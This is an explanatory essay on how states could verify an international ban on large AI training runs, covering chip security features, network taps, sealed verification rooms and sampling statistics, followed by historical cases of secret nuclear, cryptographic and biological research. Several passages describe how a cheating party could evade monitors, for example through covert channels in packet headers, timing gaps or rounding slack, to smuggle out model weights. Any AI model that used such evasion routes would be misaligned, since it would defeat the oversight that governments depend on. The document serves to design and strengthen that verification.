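Suppose the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations, and a Chinese company declares that its chips spent the past three months answering customers' questions. Baker and colleagues divide the American inspectors' task into checking four claims: the company did the work it declared, that work followed the rules, the declared chips did no other large job, and the company has no large undeclared cluster. "Large" means thousands of advanced chips running for months. Good evidence for three of these claims is worth little if nobody can check the fourth, because a company that wants to cheat will look for the claim that is hardest to check.

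### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. In theory, each could verify all four claims on its own, so states that used several would have backups.

| Layer | What it observes | What the verifier learns | How it can fail | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The programs, models and data on each chip | Signed records of jobs, and test results | A flaw or back door in the chip | Features exist but are probably too weak to stop a state |
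| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Whether the traffic matches the declared work | Encryption, hidden messages or a cable without a tap | Needs new devices and better analysis |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Roughly how much work the chips did | A forbidden job small enough to fit within the margin of error | Has unsolved technical problems |
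| Whistleblowers | What staff notice at work | Reports of suspected violations | Few people know, or they stay loyal | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Answers to agreed questions | Contradictions and slips | Staff lie convincingly | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Messages, computer networks and informants | Whatever its spies can get | Good counter-intelligence | Already in use |

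The first layer would rely on reports generated by the AI chips themselves. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could then sign a record of every job. Confidential Computing runs an agreed program on data that each side keeps hidden from the other. A verifier could use it to test a model without seeing the weights or showing the prover the test questions. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic.

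These features have a mixed record, though. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw once a chip has left the factory, and replacing 4 million Nvidia H100s would cost about $120 billion.

Network taps and sensors are separate devices, so engineers can keep them simple and add them to chips already in use. However, they provide less precise information. A power meter may show that the chips did more work than the company declared, but not what the extra work was for.

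The other three layers depend largely on people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini names 1,254, so a company would have to trust many employees with a secret training run. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors meet these employees regularly and in person to make them harder to silence. Staff would also need to see part of what their employer declared, because they can't report a false declaration they haven't read.

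Interviews with staff can reveal contradictions even when nobody wants to talk. They can also reveal trade secrets, so the two sides would agree beforehand to limit the questions. An inspector might ask whether anyone ran a job last week that isn't in the log, but not how the company trains its models. Interviews are less effective at a closed facility because the owner can choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely. As AI does more of the research, fewer people need to know about a secret project.

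### From the cable to the verdict

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), describes one design in enough detail to follow from start to finish. It is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. It assumes that prover and verifier are rival states with the best hackers in the world, and that neither trusts the other's chips. For a model that answers customers' questions, the check would go like this:

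1. The prover cuts a group of servers off from every network except one link, and the verifier puts a tap on that link.
2. The tap turns each slice of traffic into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the data. Only the hashes leave the building. The prover keeps the data and can no longer change it without the verifier finding out.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random and sends the list in through a one-way link.
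4. The prover delivers the matching data to a sealed room inside its own facility, along with the model and the settings it used. If any data is missing or gives a different hash, the prover has failed the check.
5. Computers in the room repeat the calculation. They check that it gives the same output and that the agreement allowed it, for example because the model is on an approved list.
6. The computers release a verdict. If all is well, it need contain little more than the hashes they checked.

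The order matters because the prover has to commit to its records before it knows which ones the verifier will pick, so it can't run a forbidden job and then invent a record of a permitted one when the verifier asks.

The prover also has to be sure that the tap isn't sending out secrets. For three decades, nuclear arms control researchers tried to build electronics that both sides could trust, but succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could put a back door into a chip just by changing the impurities in its silicon, a change that even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal. Cankaya therefore relies on optical splitters, pieces of fused glass that send the same light to each side. The prover calculates the hashes itself and compares them with the tap's output.

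The prover might also try to smuggle data past the tap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would make this harder. A prover could hide data in network message header fields whose values the sender can choose freely, so the device overwrites those fields with random numbers that both sides help to generate. It also sends messages on a fixed schedule, because a prover could otherwise encode data in the gaps between them.

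### Why the verifier's computers need an air gap too

To repeat a calculation, the verifier's computers need the model's weights and the customer's question in readable form. If one of the computers had a hidden radio or an internet connection, the verifier could use it to steal this data. The computers therefore stay in the sealed room, where the prover can monitor everything that comes out. The verifier supplies the computers and guards them against tampering, since the prover would benefit from making them approve everything.

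Cankaya recommends at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They should have different hardware and software, so that one flaw doesn't affect them all. Nothing leaves the room unless their results agree. The installation might fit into three server racks, which would make it much easier to guard than a data centre.

The sealed room needs stricter protection than the prover's servers. A hidden channel of one kilobit per second would take about 250 years to carry a one-terabyte model out of the data centre, so a verifier might tolerate it. But in the sealed room, even a few leaked bits could reveal something valuable about a model or a customer. A malicious computer could even send a signal through a deliberate wrong answer, because the verifier would notice that the disagreement had blocked the verdict. The two sides would have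 to agree on how many such faults to accept before investigating.

This arrangement would let inspectors check an isolated facility without connecting any of their equipment to the training network. But a company with many data centres would have to either use many sealed rooms, each of which could leak, or share one room among several sites and send encrypted secrets between them. Cankaya does not choose between these options.

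### How many records to check

The verifier can catch widespread cheating with surprisingly few checks. If a fraction *f* of the records shows a violation and the verifier picks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

*P(detect) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

If 1% of records show a violation and the verifier checks 300 at random, each check has a 99% chance of missing. The chance that all 300 miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

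| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are violations | Chance of detection if 0.1% are violations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Three hundred checks work about as well for a billion records as for a million, so repeating the calculations takes little computing power even at the largest sites.

But the formula covers only recorded work. Suppose a site does 100,000 jobs, of which 1,000 break the rules, and the prover keeps 900 of those off the record. Only about 0.1% of the remaining records show a violation, and the chance of finding one in 300 checks falls from 95% to 26%. If the prover hides all 1,000, the chance is zero however many records the verifier checks. The verifier therefore needs a tap on every cable that leaves the monitored servers, inspections to look for other cables, and a chip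 count to show that no servers are missing.

The formula also assumes that the computers detect every violation they check. If they detect only half, 300 checks have a 78% chance of catching at least one. More checks can make up for that, but they also produce more false alarms. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000, a million checks a day would produce 100 false alarms.

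Some violations are easy to define, such as using a model that isn't on the approved list. Others, such as using an approved model for a disinformation campaign, would require AI "inspector agents" to use judgement. Readers who commented on Cankaya's draft argued that these agents would raise so many false alarms that a cheat could hide among them and teach the verifier to ignore warnings. Cankaya acknowledges that the two sides need an agreed way to tell a technical fault from cheating, but doesn't provide one. Until somebody does, the 95% figure measures only the chance of finding something suspicious, which wouldn't be enough to prove a violation.

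### Work that never crosses the tap

A tap on the link to the outside world works best for a model that serves customers, because their questions and the model's answers have to cross that link. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other, so the tap would record very little about a forbidden model that stayed on site. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their device stops the results of secret work from leaving the facility but doesn't prevent the work from being done.

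This makes models that a developer uses only in-house especially hard to monitor. Inspectors can at least compare the public version of a model with the one the company declared, but they can't do this for an undisclosed model.

Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at a data centre's boundary would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the site. For a one-gigawatt site, which Epoch AI estimates would cost $38 billion, that is under $4 million. Taps inside the cluster could record the exchanges between chips, but they are harder to install and would have to handle far more data. A tap on the cables between racks would also miss data sent between chips in the same rack.

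Training is also harder to repeat. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If a verifier allows for such differences, a cheat can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 200,000 chips could hide about 40 megabits per second in its models' answers, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This estimate assumes the worst case, in which the site runs at full capacity and the cheat controls every answer. The cheat could not hide data this way if the verifier could reproduce the answers exactly.

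Exact repetition already seems practical when a model is answering questions. DeepSeek published software for this with its V4 model, and Cankaya argues that other common systems also give identical results under fixed conditions. A critic who had called the requirement a "re-engineering nightmare" accepted this point but still said training was different. Each training step depends on the ones before it, and a single unpredictable component can change the result. Repeating a sampled step would also require a saved copy of the model from shortly before it.

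Inspectors could instead look for a hidden model in the computers' memory. They would fill the memory with random numbers, then ask for some of the numbers back. A computer with a secret model in its memory wouldn't have room for all the numbers, so it would have to fetch some from elsewhere, and the delay would reveal the model. Cankaya expects the check to take tens of minutes for the fast memory in a group of servers and hours for their built-in drives. It would detect only a model that was still stored there during the check. The engineering firm Amodo Design has just begun experiments on the method.

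These methods cover only the chips that inspectors know about. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to check where a chip is by timing its replies to trusted servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds of a server's request can be no more than 500 kilometres from that server. A chip behind an air gap can't reply, so inspectors at an isolated site would have to count the chips in person.

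### Slowing the connections between chips

Inspectors could avoid much of this difficulty by making large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart, whose 2024 report also came from MIRI, propose dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips. The chips in each group would have fast connections to each other but only a slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry answers to customers, which are small amounts of text, but would be too slow for the updates that groups have to exchange during a large training run.

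If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second, as Cankaya and colleagues assume, a group of 128 chips produces 256,000 tokens, or about 1 megabyte of text, every second. The updates for a model with a trillion weights take up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits each. At that rate, sending them once would take about 23 days, and ordinary training sends updates many thousands of times.

The limit would have to be strict. Chatbots usually wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting, roughly fifty times the size of the text itself. If the limit were high enough to allow this formatting, a group could send the same updates in about 11 hours, or under 3 if it compressed each number to 4 bits. Newer training methods also exchange updates less often. Inspectors might therefore have to require the company to remove the formatting before data leaves the group.

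This method suits a secretive owner because inspectors need to see the cables and switches but not the code. But it also prevents large training runs that the agreement allows. A single group of 128 chips could still train a small model. If the chips were H100s, they could perform about 6 × 10²³ operations in 90 days, roughly one eight-hundredth of what xAI used for Grok 4.

### Military sites and surprise visits

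A full exemption for military sites would defeat most agreements, because a government could move its forbidden training to a base. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has no such exemption in its rules on chip use. The treaty's technical body would choose verification methods for each site based on how likely the chips are to run AI and how sensitive the site is for national security. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved devices would confirm that they stayed off.

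Inspectors can easily verify that the chips are switched off while learning almost nothing about the work the chips used to do. But a military that depends on them for intelligence or weapons design would be very reluctant to agree to a shutdown.

A small exemption might be easier to accept. A site with 5,000 H100-equivalents would need about five years to match the training compute of Grok 4, so the other side could tolerate one such site. Ten of them working together could do it in about six months, so the limit would have to apply to a country's total, and inspectors would need to follow chips from the factory to check that the military hadn't received more than its share. Governments could also keep large AI clusters away from sensitive sites, as an Oxford report on verification recommends, so that inspectors don't have to pass unrelated secrets to reach them.

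An agreement could allow challenge inspections of undeclared sites, in which one party demands to visit a suspicious building at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows such inspections and lets the host cover sensitive equipment unrelated to the treaty. Inspectors at an AI facility could likewise accept a tour with screens and documents hidden, as long as they saw the chips, cables and cooling equipment. The host would accompany them throughout, as in nuclear arms control.

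Such a visit would be better at finding a data centre than at showing what it had been used for. At 72 chips to a rack, a cluster of 10,000 chips fills about 140 racks. If the owner removed them overnight, the empty hall and its oversized cooling system would probably still show that they had been there, but the owner could delete a forbidden model much faster and leave less evidence. The other side might treat a refused visit as a sign of cheating, but a government could also refuse because the building held some other secret.

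Inspectors can reduce the need for surprise visits by watching construction. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks the design of nuclear plants while they are being built to make sure they have no hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres, and installing tamper-evident cameras to show whether anyone removes chips later.

### Prototypes and field tests

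The most substantial field test of AI verification on record is only starting. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, from the start-up Lucid Computing, describes an 18-month project on two servers with 16 H100 chips at a government-funded research institute. Lucid will install devices to check where the chips are, how their owner uses them and which model is loaded on them. The institute will then attack the system with methods that Lucid hasn't reviewed, such as false power readings, hidden network channels and physical tampering. Lucid and the institute have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails.

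Lucid aims to estimate the chips' work from their power use with an error of no more than 10%. That would be good for a prototype but too imprecise for a large site. At a site with 100,000 H100s, a 10% error could leave the work of 10,000 chips unaccounted for. This is why Baker and colleagues consider sensors most useful where the agreement can tolerate a fairly large error.

Lucid Computing says that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. It cites an assessment by Amodo, which found good progress on the algorithms for repeating calculations but much less on turning them into a working system. Amodo graded three areas as not on track: the security of the computers that would repeat the calculations, the secure installation of taps, and the physical protection of sites. It also found that nobody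 had begun to attack such a system to find its weaknesses.

Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* is a laboratory notebook on how to design a device that records network traffic by hashing it. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their own device in software at 39 megabits per second, but a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. They note that other engineers have already built fast versions of the main parts, and they expect a small team to need only a few months for a demonstration. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no prototype for a more ambitious idea, in which several countries would have to approve a training run cryptographically before it could start.

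Monitoring may also be too expensive. Cankaya thinks companies and governments would accept a system that cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The critic of exact repetition warned that the bigger problem would be lost performance if companies had to give up fast but unpredictable software. Honest companies would lose performance too, which would give them a reason to move their work to unmonitored chips.

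Zero-knowledge proofs could one day make the sealed room unnecessary. Such a proof lets a company show mathematically that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that these proofs give a cryptographic guarantee, while methods such as repeating parts of a training run give only a statistical one. But they are slow. In one experiment, a GPU needed 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. The slowness matters less if the verifier checks only a random sample of the work. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If none of them revealed a violation, the verifier could be 95% sure that less than 0.03% of the declared work broke the rules. The proofs would require much more computation for a larger model, and they can't yet reproduce the exact rounding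 of AI chips.

### Two timetables

Researchers disagree more about what to rely on first than about whether verification is possible. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology. It also concludes that detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI weapons would face severe political and technical obstacles, and that research and policy work now would make later agreements cheaper and safer.

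The estimated timetable depends on the type of agreement. States could already verify that they were pooling resources for a shared project. They couldn't yet verify compliance with rules about what a data centre computes, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Verification of agreements on AI weapons would improve only from "very limited" to "limited" over that time. The estimate for data centres assumes that states will install special verification hardware and build a secure data centre that both sides trust. It also includes some pessimistic assumptions, such as that companies will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

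Scher and Thiergart also found that most methods needed years of research, but they put more weight on physical access. If governments wanted an agreement soon, inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras without waiting for new technology. They also thought engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure processor in less than two years. It would sit beside each AI chip in a tamper-proof case and check what the chip was doing.

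The method states could use soonest at an isolated facility is to have inspectors count the chips in person, but the owner would like this method least. The inspectors wouldn't need the weights, but they would learn the layout, hardware and defences of a site built to keep foreigners out. The confidential methods would reveal less but take longer to develop. Even if serious work had started when Harack and colleagues published their report, their five-year timeline would run until mid-2030. The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to isolate their research by 2028 or 2029, so closed training facilities could exist before anyone has a reliable way to inspect them.

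## What happened when earlier sciences went secret?

Scientists and governments have hidden dangerous research before, and historians now know much about what happened. This section uses four episodes between 1939 and 1997 to test four claims often made about AI: that halting publication hides a programme, that a secret discovery stays secret, that outsiders would notice a very large programme, and that inspections can settle ambiguous evidence.

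### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

News that a neutron could split a uranium atom reached American physicists in January 1939. If each split released enough new neutrons to cause further splits, a chain reaction would follow, and perhaps a bomb. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed what happened next from letters and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep such results among themselves. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, which Fermi took to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction and Szilard took to mean assuming the worst.

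On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was working on the same problem. In his memoir in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard remembered telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. By Weart's summary, he was vaguer in the letter, writing that steps to prevent publication might be needed and that a cable would follow if anyone agreed on them. No cable came for weeks, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

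Szilard's friends then proposed that physicists still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Under the plan, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Fermi reluctantly held back his results, Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and two prominent British physicists promised support.

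Joliot refused. The official American history of the bomb project, Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes this to a single published letter. Weart found several reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and doubted that two refugees could hold every laboratory to a pact. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. The manuscripts would probably reach Germany anyway. A mistaken American press release had also led the French to think that somebody in Washington had already announced their discovery.

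Most of the other important laboratories had accepted a plan to withhold fission research, but it failed because the French refused to join. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper prompted physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and official research began in both countries.

American physicists withheld research on fission from publication in 1940. Szilard held back his calculations for a reactor and persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting the element later called plutonium. In June two Berkeley physicists reported a step towards making plutonium without realising its importance, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists,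 which decided what to print. The physicists arranged this without the government, and the committee promised authors that their papers would eventually be published with the original date.

It is uncertain whether the secrecy kept anything decisive from Germany. Fermi and a colleague had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. At Szilard's urging, Columbia kept the measurement secret. German scientists rejected graphite after making their own measurements, and Weart thinks publication might have changed the course of the war. But *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) argues that the German measurements were correct and the graphite was impure. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) also finds that the Germans were right to think their graphite impractical, and adds that both sides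 used a wrong value in their calculations. There is still some case for withholding the American measurement, because it might have encouraged the Germans to try purer graphite.

Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov) had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. While serving in the Soviet air force, he looked for new papers on uranium and found none. Open publications on the subject had disappeared from mid-1940, according to Dyakov (2013), a history of the institute where Flyorov had worked. Flyorov concluded that foreign governments had classified the research because they were trying to build a bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin.

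He was right, but the evidence does not establish that his letter started the Soviet bomb project, as the popular story has it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. The official responsible for wartime science later recalled Flyorov's letters as an essential factor, according to the encyclopedia article *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, which also lists a study of distorted versions of them in print. Soviet intelligence had a better source. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says that a spy got a British report on the feasibility of a bomb to Moscow in October 1941. Nobody acted on it. The Germans were approaching the city, and the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a modest research project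 in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work, and made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

Publication had helped Soviet physicists more directly than silence did. In 1940 Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, published a method for calculating the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain a chain reaction. He had wondered whether to publish it. Two Soviet physicists used it to calculate that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of the right kind of uranium. The halt in publication hid such methods, but Flyorov knew the field well enough to infer from the missing papers that a secret project existed.

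AI companies have Joliot's problem, since a company that withholds its research while others publish may lose credit, customers and investment. But everybody already knows that these companies are building frontier models, so outsiders learn little from a general silence. They learn more when a company goes quiet on one narrow subject, especially if the same researchers had been publishing on it.

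Theft is also more useful in AI. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, yet the Soviet Union needed four more years to test a copy, and by 1951 its nuclear programme involved more than 600,000 people. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only suitable hardware to run it. Completing a model would also produce no detectable signal like that of a bomb test. American instruments detected the first Soviet test, in August 1949, and President Truman announced it three weeks later. Holloway points out in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the test might have stayed secret without that detection system, which was barely ready in time.

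### Public-key cryptography, 1970 to 1997

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, wondered whether they could do without one. He got the idea from a wartime telephone researcher's proposal, described in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998). The receiver adds noise to the line, so an eavesdropper hears only noise, but the receiver knows what to subtract. The sender needs no secret because the receiver takes part in the encryption.

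Ellis's colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do this with prime numbers. His version differed slightly from the system now known as RSA, but a toy version of either fits in a few lines. In RSA, the receiver might choose the primes 3 and 11, and publish their product, 33, and the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to a private exponent, 7, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4 back. Anyone who can split 33 into its primes can work out the private exponent, so real systems use primes hundreds of digits long.

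GCHQ kept these discoveries secret, and American academics soon rediscovered them. The table uses the dates that an O'Reilly textbook gives for GCHQ's internal reports.

| Discovery | At GCHQ | In public | GCHQ's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Encryption can work without a shared secret key** | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years |
| **A practical system using prime numbers** | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | About 4 years |
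| **Two people can agree on a key over an open line** | Williamson, 1974 to 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years at most |

Ellis defended the secrecy in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. He wrote that most scientists want to publish first, but that cryptography is most valuable when potential adversaries know as little as possible about it. GCHQ released his account in December 1997, 27 years after his first report. By then public-key systems were protecting commerce on the internet. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Whitfield Diffie accepted the British claim of parallel invention. Although GCHQ hid its earlier discovery for decades, outsiders came up with the idea themselves after about six years.

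GCHQ's secrecy also left no gap in the literature for someone like Flyorov to notice, because the agency had never published on the subject. When a company stops publishing, outsiders can compare its output before and after, which they can't do with a company that has never published.

The NSA, GCHQ's American counterpart, then tried to influence what academics published. In 1977 one of its employees warned an engineering society that discussing cryptography at international meetings might break export law. The following year the government put a secrecy order on an encryption device that computer scientist George Davida had tried to patent, but withdrew the order after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send cryptography papers to the agency before publication. Davida,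 who was in the group, dissented.

Authors could decline to send a paper or ignore the agency's advice. Some cooperated, but public research kept growing, much of it abroad. Breit's committee also had no legal powers in 1940, but it achieved far more. The editors of the main journals supported it, and France was falling to the German army. Cryptographers in 1981 faced no such emergency, and many of them thought strong public encryption was a good thing.

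A new way of training a model can also be a short idea that several people are close to having. Anthropic and OpenAI have already reached one secret result separately, the discovery of weaknesses in internet cryptography. Diffie and Hellman needed little equipment, but a training method that works only at a very large scale may stay secret for longer, because few outsiders can afford the experiments that would reveal it. Nobody can rediscover a particular set of weights, though a rival can train a model that does the same things.

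Unlike GCHQ, AI companies want to sell what they discover, and a product on sale shows competitors what is possible. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months, compared with GCHQ's six-year lead, though that doesn't show how long a company could keep a method secret if it never used it in public.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It allows work on them for peaceful and protective purposes, such as making vaccines. The treaty has no inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

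The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines. Biopreparat did some of that work, which made the cover convincing, but its main purpose was to develop weapons from diseases including plague, smallpox and anthrax. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites, and many of them knew only their own part of the work.

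In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States said in 1980 that it suspected a leak from a nearby military laboratory, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The cause remained in dispute until the early 1990s, when a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson visited the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

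Proof of the wider Soviet biological weapons programme came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described an effort far larger than Western intelligence had assumed. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that made little sense for vaccine work, but their hosts denied working on weapons. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, who had helped prepare the deception, left for the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

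Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, shows that a very large programme can hide inside civilian science, at least in a police state. It also suggests caution about relying on insiders to expose secret work. Suppose 1,000 people knew enough to expose Biopreparat and it took 15 years for one of them to do so convincingly. That is one exposure per 15,000 person-years. At the same rate, a secret AI site known to 300 people would have about a 2% chance of exposure each year. This estimate rests on a single defection and an invented number of insiders, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

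The technology itself made biological weapons programs easier to hide. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, cites the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare biological weapons with missiles in fixed silos. A silo is large and has no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, a vaccine or a weapon, and the factory around it may be full of legitimate trade secrets. Governments later tried and failed to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Daley attributes the failure partly to disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls, so the technology was not the only obstacle.

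For verification, AI resembles missile silos in some ways and the fermenters used to make biological weapons in others. Satellites can find a large data centre, as they can a silo, but the same chips can serve customers one month and train a forbidden model the next. Model weights, like pathogens, are tiny compared with the buildings that produced them. A thief can grow more of a pathogen from a small sample, and can copy a stolen file of weights as many times as he likes.

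Secret AI work at a private company would differ from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, mainly in how much freedom the staff have. Biopreparat's scientists worked for a state that controlled their travel, their jobs and the press. Employees of American AI companies can resign, move to a competitor or speak to a reporter, though they may lose their jobs for speaking. A secret project at one of these companies would therefore probably leak faster than Biopreparat did. If a state took over the work, vetted a small staff and moved them to an isolated site, they would lose much of that freedom, and the Soviet record would be a better guide to how long the project could stay secret.

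### The nuclear test ban talks, 1958 to 1963

Biopreparat flourished under a treaty with no inspections. In the nuclear test ban talks, which began in Geneva in 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to agree on inspections and failed. They could detect tests in the air from a distance, but an underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and seismologists couldn't always tell the two apart. Inspectors could settle a doubtful case by visiting the site.

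The Americans had once wanted about 20 inspections a year. By early 1963, as Daley recounts, they were asking for seven and Nikita Khrushchev was offering three. Khrushchev saw inspectors as likely spies, and inspections did create opportunities for espionage. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a scientist.

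Suppose, for illustration, that instruments record 50 ambiguous tremors a year, one of which is a secret test, and inspectors pick sites at random. Three visits would have a 6% chance of finding the test, and seven would have a 14% chance. If five of the tremors were tests, the chances of finding at least one would be 28% and 55%. Seven visits are clearly better than three, but a suspicious senator could call either number useless, even though either might deter a government that fears exposure. Real inspectors would also improve their chances by choosing the most suspicious tremors.

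The argument became harder to settle when American scientists worked out that a country could muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. In 1966 an American experiment in a Mississippi salt dome confirmed the principle, reducing the signal by a factor of about 70. During the talks, though, nobody knew how practical the method was, and both sides drew on real science that couldn't settle the question. According to Daley, opponents of a complete ban assumed that a cheat could do it easily, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught.

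In August 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. They could check these bans without visiting each other's territory. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, and each carried out more after the treaty than before it. Disagreement over inspections can't fully explain the outcome, because weapons scientists and generals on both sides wanted to keep testing.

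An AI agreement could end the same way. Governments might limit very large training runs, which need conspicuous buildings, but leave out smaller sites, military computing or companies' internal use of their own models. Developers would then have a reason to move work into whatever the agreement left out. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer, without another training run, so a limit on training could miss important progress.

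The evidence would also be weaker than it was in 1963. An underground test is a single event that instruments in other countries may detect, whereas a training run is months of calculation that sends no signal across a border. The governments that signed the test ban owned their test sites and could make promises about them. An AI treaty would need private companies to admit inspectors, and those companies have secrets to protect from competitors.

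An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. Countries began signing the treaty in 1996. Daley cites the group as evidence that joint technical work can come before political agreement, but thinks a similar effort for AI would have to move much faster. Daley writes that a system "provides information, not a warning" if it discovers a forbidden training run only after somebody has trained and copied the model.

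### How far four cases can take the argument

These cases suggest that outsiders can suspect a secret programme long before they can prove anything about it, and that suspicion often changes little. Moscow did nothing for almost a year after receiving the British report on the bomb, and Biopreparat kept working for a decade after the deaths at Sverdlovsk. Secrets lasted longest when only insiders could reveal them, but anyone with the right mathematics could make GCHQ's discoveries independently.

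A selective choice of cases could support a stronger conclusion. Taken alone, the carbon measurement favors secrecy, Biopreparat favors openness, and the treaty of 1963 suggests that inspections are hopeless. But in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles, and each let the other inspect its missile bases and station inspectors outside one of its factories. That treaty shows that fear of espionage doesn't always prevent inspections, although missiles are easier to count than computations.

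Historians can also study only the secrets that came out. A programme that a government hid successfully and then closed would be missing from the record, so the known cases probably make secrecy look less durable than it is. All four cases also involved governments or academics, rather than a private company that sold one version of a dangerous technology to the public while using a stronger version to build the next.

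## Does secrecy make an AI race worse, and agreement harder?

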